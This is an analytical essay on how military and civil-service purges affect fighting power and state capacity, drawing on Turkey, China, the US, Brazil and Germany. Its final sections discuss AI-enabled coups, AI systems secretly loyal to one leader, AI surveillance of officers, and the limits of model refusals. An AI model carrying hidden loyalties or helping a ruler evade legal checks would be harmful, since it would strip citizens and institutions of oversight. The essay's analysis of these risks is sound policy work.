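Even so, Turkey sent troops into Syria that August. They took months to capture the town of al-Bab and lost about 70 soldiers in the whole operation. Later campaigns went better. These campaigns show that an army can keep fighting after a large purge. But Turkey's opponents were militias and a worn-out Syrian army, so the campaigns are weak evidence of how Turkey would have done against a strong air force.

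An earlier purge may have helped cause Turkey's 2016 coup attempt. In 2012 a court convicted more than 300 officers of plotting a coup in 2003, largely on the basis of digital documents supposedly written that year. The documents contained traces of software that Microsoft didn't release until 2007. The officers were eventually acquitted, but by then others had been promoted into their posts, and some of those replacements joined the coup attempt.

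### China's high command

The Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces, shrank from seven members in 2022 to two by late 2026. In August 2026 the state removed Zhang Youxia, the second-in-command, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff (AsiaOne, *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body*, 2026). The party expelled both the next month, accusing them of disloyalty, corruption and dereliction of duty (The Straits Times, *China expels two top generals from party and military, alleging disloyalty, corruption*, 2026). State media said their cases involved "exceptionally large sums of money" (CNA, *China expels generals accused of graft from Communist Party*, 2026).

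At a meeting in October, the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee confirmed 33 expulsions, according to *China's Military Purge Explained for US Readers* (Mann, 2026). The meeting's official summary, People's Daily's *Communique of the Fifth Plenary Session of the 20th Central Committee* (2026), credits the leadership with removing "serious dangers hidden within the Party, the state, and the military". Zhang Shengmin, who oversees discipline in the armed forces, is the only member of the Central Military Commission left besides Xi Jinping. He joined the Politburo at the same meeting, according to ABC News' *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (2026).

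The think tank CSIS (2026) has the best count of the wider purge, listing 101 generals and lieutenant generals whom China's leadership purged or may have purged between 2022 and February 20, 2026. Fravel's *Assessing Xi's Unprecedented Purges of China's Military* counts roughly 176 leadership posts, so the purge could have reached more than half of the senior command. But only 36 of the 101 cases are confirmed, and the other 65 officers are missing or have skipped important meetings, according to The Cipher Brief. Some may be ill or retired, and one post can account for several officers if replacements were purged too. Removals rose from one in 2022 to 62 in 2025, according to NBC News' *How Xi's military purges could hamper China's ability to fight*.

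Xi may have wanted a better military, a more loyal one or both. The case that he wanted a better one is strongest in the Rocket Force, which controls China's land-based missiles. ISDP's *China’s Anti-Corruption Campaign in the PLA* traces a series of investigations since 2023 through that force, the defence ministry and weapons procurement. Bloomberg reported in January 2024, citing US intelligence, that corruption had left some missiles filled with water instead of fuel. Removing those responsible would increase China's fighting power. A China Leadership Monitor study of the careers of more than three dozen dismissed officers concluded that Xi mainly wanted to improve readiness, and that factional politics explains less.

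That is harder to believe of Zhang Youxia, a close ally of Xi and one of the few Chinese generals with combat experience. His purge fits Sudduth's theory better. Talmadge expects coups to be unlikely in strong one-party states such as China, so Xi could remove even a powerful general at little risk.

The effect of the purges on China's fighting power is largely guesswork, since China has not fought a major war since 1979. *Peace Disease* (Byman, 2026) lists joint operations and mission command, which means letting junior commanders decide how to carry out an order, among the military's probable weaknesses. Coup-proofing would damage these skills, but the Chinese military was weak in them long before the recent purges. In August 2026 newly promoted generals held key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China's new PLA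 leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026). Thomas Christensen, a professor at Columbia University, told NBC News that a blockade of Taiwan would still be "relatively easy". An invasion would demand far more coordination between the services.

### Senior officers removed in the United States

President Trump dismissed General Charles Brown, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, in February 2025. He thanked Brown and gave no reason. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, had called for Brown's removal before taking office and linked him to diversity programmes. On the same day Hegseth announced that he was replacing Admiral Lisa Franchetti, the head of the navy, and the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force. He said he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks to the president's orders.

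In April 2025 Trump fired General Timothy Haugh, who ran the National Security Agency, without a public explanation. The activist Laura Loomer said she had urged the president to do it because Haugh was disloyal. That June, an early assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency found that US strikes had set back Iran's nuclear programme by only a few months, while Trump said they had destroyed it. In August Hegseth dismissed the agency's head, Lieutenant General Jeffrey Kruse, citing a loss of confidence. In April 2026 Hegseth told General Randy George, the army's chief of staff, to retire more than a year before his term ended, also without a public explanation.

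Hegseth also ordered a cut of at least 20% in the number of four-star generals and admirals, arguing that the forces had too many. That is a reasonable argument for cutting posts, whoever holds them. The individual dismissals are harder to defend on performance, because the government mostly cited no failure. If officers conclude that Kruse lost his job over an unwelcome estimate, they will be slower to send another unwelcome one. Talmadge describes the same distortion of information in regimes that fear coups. No public evidence yet shows whether the removals have made US forces fight better or worse.

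### Marshall's removals in 1940 and 1941

Removing many officers quickly can also strengthen an army. When General George Marshall became the US Army's chief of staff in September 1939, promotion depended mostly on seniority, and many commanders were too old for a modern war. He set up a board of retired officers, soon known as the "plucking board", to review officers' records and pick out those who should leave. The military historian Thomas Ricks estimates that Marshall forced out at least 600 officers before the United States entered the war. Critics accused Marshall of getting rid of the army's brains, but he later said he had been eliminating "considerable arteriosclerosis".

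The US Army continued to remove officers in combat. By Ricks's count, 155 men led its divisions in battle during World War II, and their superiors relieved 16 of them for cause. Several of the 16 later commanded another division. Stalin also gave some officers a second chance, but only after having them arrested as traitors.

Marshall removed officers for age, health and performance, which a board could check against records, regardless of whether they liked him or Roosevelt. The board's members had already retired, so they could not take the vacancies. Few of the officers who remained had a reason to hide bad news or praise the president. The board must have made mistakes, and the army's later success owed a lot to American industry and two years' warning. But the case is good evidence that rapid turnover at the top does not by itself ruin an army. The criterion for removal and the lesson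 survivors draw from it probably matter more.

### Whether AI would allow narrower purges

A coup is in one way easier to detect than private disloyalty, because plotters have to contact each other. An AI system that monitored officers' calls, messages and movements might notice that three tank commanders near the capital had started meeting. A ruler who could identify the plotters this way would not need to dismiss hundreds of officers, so the army would keep most of its skill.

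A system that screens officers' contacts and movements for signs of a plot would struggle to tell plotters from good officers. A commander preparing a joint operation phones colleagues in other units, visits them and moves troops, much as a plotter would. Because plotters are rare, even an accurate system would flag mostly innocent officers, many of them probably among the best connected. Officers who knew about the system would also make fewer calls, so the army would suffer the effects of restricted contact even if no one ordered it.

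Sudduth does not discuss AI, but Sudduth's model also suggests that if officers expected to find a way around AI monitoring within a year or two, the ruler would have a reason to purge them before they did. If monitoring made coups permanently harder, a coup's chances of success would fall both now and later, and the ruler would gain no special opportunity to purge.

There is little evidence on whether AI makes purges of officers wider or narrower. The closest documented case is Turkey, where the navy combined far more data than any earlier purge had used, and the result was a very wide purge. No government appears to have shown publicly that AI helped it remove fewer officers.

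### Whether autonomous weapons would make officers less necessary

A ruler whose army needed fewer officers could purge them with less harm to its fighting power. Turkey is again a partial example. In early 2020, while its air force was still short of pilots, its armed drones destroyed many Syrian tanks and guns in Idlib province. However, Turkey had been developing the drones since before the coup attempt, and it used them in Idlib partly because Russia controlled the airspace, which made piloted flights dangerous. The drones did some of the work of the lost pilots, but people still flew them by remote control, and the army still needed officers to plan the campaign and supply the troops.

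Fully autonomous weapons could let a ruler replace soldiers rather than screen them for loyalty. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that rulers have always needed soldiers' cooperation, and that AI systems able to replace soldiers would remove this check. No army has yet replaced its officers this way, so this is a forecast. It is plausible for guarding a palace or dispersing a crowd, but in a war against a capable enemy, a ruler would still need people who could tell when the machines were failing and were willing to report it.

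The ruler would also depend heavily on whoever controlled the software. A colonel can usually take one regiment into a coup, while an engineer with access to the command system might be able to take every drone in the country. The ruler would have fewer such people to screen, but missing a disloyal one could be fatal. A nervous ruler might split control between two rival teams and require both to approve an attack, which would slow the drones in battle just as divided command slows an army.

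## Lost state capacity, and whether AI can make up for it

A purge can reduce state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. It can weaken a tax office or a school system much as it weakens an army. Suppose a ministry dismisses the official who has run its farm payments for twenty years. She knew which land records were wrong and whom to call when the computers failed, and she never wrote most of it down. Her colleagues have to cover her work until the ministry fills the post. Her successor, chosen partly for loyalty, may be less able and will know less about the job. The people who stay may avoid making decisions for fear of being dismissed next.

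These costs have different causes. The staff shortages come from the size of the cut, and any cut that large would produce them. Turnover destroys knowledge even if the ministry fills every post the next day. Only the less able successors and some of the fear come from selecting people for loyalty.

### Schools and post offices after elections

In Brazil, municipalities run about two thirds of primary schools, and politicians appoint about 60% of those schools' headmasters. Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2022), in *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services*, compared places where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with places where it narrowly won. Very close elections are almost a matter of luck, so the two groups should otherwise be alike. Where a new party took over, test scores in municipal schools were 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations lower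 a year later. The American Economic Association's *Political turnover and education quality in Brazil* (2022) reports that the drop was larger for fourth-graders than for eighth-graders. The drop is about a third the size of the gains from some of the most successful education reforms. Gallegos (2023), in *Political Turnover Negatively Affects the Quality of Public Services*, reproduced the main results.

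In an earlier draft, Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco (2018) found that a change of party raised the replacement rate by 28 percentage points for headmasters and 11 for teachers. In schools that the municipality did not control, neither staffing nor scores changed, so a local recession or crime wave can't explain the drop in scores. A lack of money can't explain it either, because education's share of the budget rose for a while. The new headmasters had less experience and the new teachers less education, but this accounted for only part of the drop. Staff also reported less training and less cooperation, so the disruption probably lowered scores too. New mayors may not have caused all of the disruption, since Toral (2024) argues in *Turnover* that election losers also reshuffle staff before they leave office.

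The Pendleton Act allows the opposite test, because it made politically motivated dismissals harder. It covered large US post offices from 1883 and many smaller ones from 1893. Aneja and Xu (2023), in *Strengthening State Capacity*, used this gradual expansion to compare 2,319 cities between 1875 and 1905. Delivery errors fell by 15–20% in the cities the law reached. Those offices had not hired more or noticeably better workers, and they had no less mail to deliver. The improvement was largest in election years, when unprotected offices replaced many of their clerks and carriers. In the American Economic Association's *Building better bureaucracy* (2024), Xu names lower turnover as the main reason.

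Moreira and Pérez (2022) studied the same law in *Civil Service Reform and Organizational Practices* and, according to Aneja and Xu, found no clear effect on the revenue customs offices collected. But they had only eleven customs districts to compare, and their estimate was too imprecise to rule out an improvement as large as the one in the post offices.

### Favouritism without turnover

In *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), Guo Xu also studied a case in which the official stayed in place and only the patron changed. Until 1930, the minister in charge of Britain's colonies could appoint governors at will. Xu counted governors as connected if they shared ancestry, an aristocratic background or an elite school with the minister. Governors served fixed six-year terms, and ministers changed during those terms, so Xu could compare the same governor in the same colony with and without a connection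 to the minister.

Colonial governors raised 4% less tax revenue a year while they were connected to the minister, mainly because they granted more exemptions to the settler elite, according to Microeconomic Insights' *The costs of public sector patronage*. Connected governors also earned 10% more, because ministers sent their friends to better-paid colonies. Both gaps disappeared after a 1930 reform limited the minister's discretion. Having gone to the same school as a minister is different from being politically loyal to him, but an official whom a president has picked for loyalty may feel just as safe from criticism.

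### Turkey's teachers and academics

Turkey's Decree 672 dismissed about 28,000 education staff less than three weeks before the 2016 school year began. Bodrumlu's master's thesis, *The Role of Bureaucratic Purges in Shaping Public Service Provision* (2024), compared districts that lost many teachers with districts that lost few, before and after the decree. It measured the lowest exam score that got a pupil into each district's top high school. An extra 1.45 dismissals per 1,000 school-age children (one standard deviation) lowered that score by about 0.05 standard deviations in the exams up to 2017, or by 0.07 with the 2018 and 2019 exams included.

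The number of teachers the ministry employed nationwide rose from about 863,000 before the purge to 882,000 halfway through the following school year. If the dismissals lowered scores, the likely reasons are that the new teachers had less experience or worked in the wrong places. Even a union close to the government said surplus teachers often could not move to where schools needed them.

The evidence is only suggestive. The government also closed the Gülen movement's own schools, which may have been concentrated in the districts that lost the most teachers, and a 2018 reform left most high schools without an entry score. Bodrumlu found no effect on crime from the dismissal of 2,360 police officers, but they were a small group spread across the whole country.

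Turkey also dismissed 5.7% of the professors at its state universities. *The Aftereffects of Mass Dismissals and Detentions of Academics at Turkish Universities* (Hosoglu and Aktürk, 2024) found that publications in the next three years were 12–14% below the earlier trend, even though the universities soon employed more academics than before. This comparison assumes that the rapid growth before 2016 would have continued. Publications fell by 14% in 2017 at the universities that had dismissed at least a tenth of their academics, and by 6% at those that had dismissed fewer than 5%. But output in the first group had already fallen by 7% in 2016, before most of the dismissals could have affected it.

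### Germany's doctors and scientists

In 1933 the Nazi government dismissed Jewish doctors from public hospitals and stopped most other Jewish doctors from treating publicly insured patients. It did the same to doctors it considered communists. Many of these doctors emigrated. This was mainly racial persecution, not loyalty screening, but it shows the effects a sudden loss of skilled people can have.

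In *Physicians and the Production of Health*, Liebert and Mäder (2022) used the expulsions to estimate how doctors affected infant mortality in German towns. One more doctor per 1,000 people, roughly a doubling of the supply, cut infant mortality by about 23%. An extra doctor made the most difference where doctors were scarce and had no measurable effect above about two per 1,000 people. A government may therefore see no harm at first from cutting an overstaffed service, but the same cut could be disastrous in one that is already short-staffed.

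The damage can last for decades. *The Long-Term Direct and External Effects of Jewish Expulsions in Nazi Germany* found lasting harm to the education of German children who lived through the persecution. Fabian Waldinger compared German science departments that lost staff to the Nazi dismissals with departments that lost buildings to Allied bombs. The bombed departments had recovered by the 1960s, but those that lost staff were still publishing less in 1980.

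### What the United States lost in 2025

Most of the Americans who left the civil service in 2025 were not singled out for disloyalty, so their departure mainly shows the effects of a smaller workforce and turnover. The journal *Science* counted about 10,000 people with doctorates in science and health fields who left the government that year, 14% of all such staff. The National Weather Service lost more than 550 of its roughly 4,200 employees. Some of its offices launched fewer weather balloons or stopped working through the night. By August, the agency had permission to hire 450 people.

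Other agencies reversed themselves within days. In February the Energy Department dismissed staff at the agency that looks after US nuclear weapons, then withdrew nearly all of the dismissals. Managers struggled to reach some of the staff because they had already lost access to their work email. The Associated Press reported that up to 350 people had received notices, while the department said fewer than 50. The Department of Agriculture also tried to bring back staff it had dismissed from work on bird flu.

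In July 2025 the State Department laid off 1,353 people, including 246 diplomats. It chose them based on the office they were assigned to on one day in May, so a diplomat who spoke a rare language could lose their job because of a temporary posting in Washington. The diplomats' union estimated that about a quarter of the Foreign Service left in 2025, including staff of USAID, the abolished aid agency. In the union's survey, 86% of respondents said the changes had made it harder to carry out foreign policy, though unhappy members may have been more likely to respond.

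The government can point to services that held up. The Department of Veterans Affairs lost almost 30,000 employees in the 2025 fiscal year but processed a record number of disability claims. The Social Security Administration reported much shorter waits on its main phone line after losing thousands of staff. Its inspector general found the figures accurate, but the average wait excluded time spent waiting for a callback, and the agency had moved about 1,000 employees from local offices to the phones. The tax service lost about a quarter of its workforce, and its independent watchdog still judged the 2025 filing season a success. But most of those employees left late in the season or after it, so the season was a weak test of how the service would perform without them.

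It is often hard to tell whether losing an employee made a difference. When floods killed more than 130 people in Texas in July 2025, the local weather office had lost the experienced official who coordinated warnings with local authorities. But it had extra forecasters on duty that night and issued its warnings. Nobody can say whether that official would have got more people to act on them.

The payroll savings are small. If each of the roughly 200,000 jobs lost had cost $140,000 a year in pay and benefits, the government would save $28 billion a year, or 0.4% of its $7 trillion budget. DOGE claimed $214 billion in savings, mostly from contracts, grants and other sources, but outside analysts could verify only a fraction. Total federal spending rose in 2025.

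Choosing people for loyalty can leave an office less able to do its job, and the clearest example is the federal prosecutor's office in eastern Virginia. In September 2025 President Trump forced out its chief prosecutor, who had doubted the evidence against two of the president's opponents. The replacement, Lindsey Halligan, had been one of Trump's lawyers and had never prosecuted a case. She soon obtained indictments of both opponents, one of them the former FBI director James Comey. In November a judge dismissed both cases because Halligan's appointment was unlawful and no career prosecutor had signed the indictments with her.

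### Whether the cost restrains rulers

If a purge damages services, a ruler who needs those services has a reason to hold back. Akhtari and colleagues found some support for this in Brazil. New parties replaced school staff two to three times as much in poor municipalities, where earlier research suggests that voters care less about education spending. The mayors apparently did more damage where they expected less political harm from it. The Energy Department's retreat is also consistent with this, since a mistake with nuclear weapons could hurt any president politically.

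But the damage from a purge restrains a ruler only if it comes soon and affects someone the ruler needs. The Turkish government dismissed its teachers just before the school term, and Germany did not reinstate its Jewish doctors in response to infant deaths. A ruler may also not believe that a purge will do damage. Officials who warn of a breakdown have an obvious interest in saying so, and those who would know best may already have been dismissed.

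### The argument that AI removes the restraint

*AI-Enabled Coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, is about people who use AI to seize power, not AI systems that seize it themselves (AXRP, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, 2025). The paper extends its argument about soldiers to officials. A ruler with enough capable AI systems could dismiss the people who collect taxes, run the police and keep records, and govern without them.

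Applied to a purge, the argument rests on these premises:

- Rulers keep officials they distrust because they need the work done.
- AI can do enough of that work.
- The AI will obey the ruler even when an official would refuse.
- The ruler can keep control of the AI.

AI could make a larger purge possible by taking over only part of a department's work. Suppose a department has 1,000 officials and needs 800 to keep its services running. The minister distrusts 300 of them but can dismiss only 200 without a breakdown. If AI takes over a quarter of the work, the department needs only 600 people, and the minister can dismiss all 300.

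The example treats officials as interchangeable, which they aren't. If the 300 include the only people who understand the payment system, the department could stop working after the first ten dismissals. The first premise is also true of only some governments, because some rulers never accepted the restraint.

### What government AI does so far

Governments have considered replacing officials with AI. In May 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, told Congress that AI would help the tax service keep up collections with fewer people. The service later gave an AI agent to several offices that had lost staff, to help with tasks such as searching and summarising case files. The Social Security Administration uses an automated agent to answer its main phone line, and staff take the calls it can't resolve. Agencies have also bought chatbots for general office work, at first for a dollar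 or less per agency.

Some early attempts went badly. ProPublica reported that a DOGE engineer had used a language model to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs could cancel. The program read only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and valued some contracts worth $35,000 at $34 million. Staff at the Food and Drug Administration told CNN that the agency's chatbot, Elsa, had invented studies. The agency said that using Elsa was voluntary.

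In a British trial with 20,000 civil servants, participants estimated that an AI assistant saved them 26 minutes a day. A smaller trial at the Department for Business and Trade found no evidence that the time saved made staff more productive.

All of these cases date from 2024 and 2025, and the models of late 2026 are far more capable, so the mistakes are weak evidence of what AI could do in a ministry now. For written work such as drafting, checking claims and maintaining software, the second premise is already plausible. Two obstacles remain however capable the model is. It can't learn what the dismissed official never wrote down, and someone has to connect it to decades-old computer systems that only a few employees understand. A government that purges staff before automating their work may lose the people it needs to set up the automation.

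People also still do the work that requires legal authority or physical presence, such as signing decisions, inspecting farms, questioning witnesses and negotiating with other governments. A ruler could change the law to let software sign decisions, but a court or a foreign ministry might not accept the signature. No government appears to have publicly replaced a purged department with AI.

The third premise is more worrying because it concerns the tasks an official is most likely to refuse. A tax office could keep most of its human staff and use AI only to pick which opponents to audit. That would take little automation and would remove the moment when an inspector might object. Davidson and colleagues are particularly concerned about AI systems built to be loyal to one leader rather than the law, and about hidden loyalties that nobody else can detect.

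### Dependence on the companies that supply AI

The fourth premise may fail if a government relies on a private company that can refuse to serve it. An agency that has replaced its staff with a company's model could lose much of its capacity in an afternoon if the company refused service. But the company has this influence only once the government depends on it, and the government can put pressure on the company through contracts, regulation and the courts. It can also buy from a competitor or run a model with downloadable weights on its own machines, where no supplier can switch it off. Switching would take time and might reduce quality, so dependence would delay a determined government but probably not stop it.

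Some companies also restrict what their customers may do. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the US Defense Department use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted permission to use them for any lawful purpose. On February 27, 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a risk to the military's supply chain. In March a federal judge in California suspended these measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

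The department made the serious argument that an elected government answers to voters and a company doesn't. If the law allows a use, it is not obvious why a supplier should have a veto. Anthropic replied that the law had not caught up with what AI can do, such as combining records that the government can already buy legally into a profile of almost anyone.

The dispute shows that a company may be willing to lose business over such a rule, but that doing so may achieve little. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department within hours. It said the agreement contained similar limits, and it added more explicit wording on domestic surveillance after critics objected. A government that wanted no limits could keep looking until it found a supplier that required none.

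Such rules might not cover a purge anyway. A ministry that searches its own employees' work accounts could say it is an employer checking its own systems, not a state spying on the public. The supplier might never find out about the searches, especially on a classified network where it can't see what its customer asks the AI.

### Models that refuse

A company can also train a model to refuse certain requests, such as one to list the officials who oppose the president. Davidson and colleagues recommend training AI systems to obey the law and to refuse to help with coups. This could stop a careless official, or one who has access to only one model. It is much weaker against a government with a choice of models, some of which will have no such training. A model also can't refuse a request because of its purpose if that purpose is hidden. A search for poor performers may look like routine personnel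 work, whatever the minister plans to do with the list.

A model's refusal also achieves less than an official's, because the person who asked may be the only one who knows about it. An official who refuses can resign in public, warn colleagues or testify about the order. When the prosecutors in Virginia kept their names off the indictments, the judge could see who had not signed.
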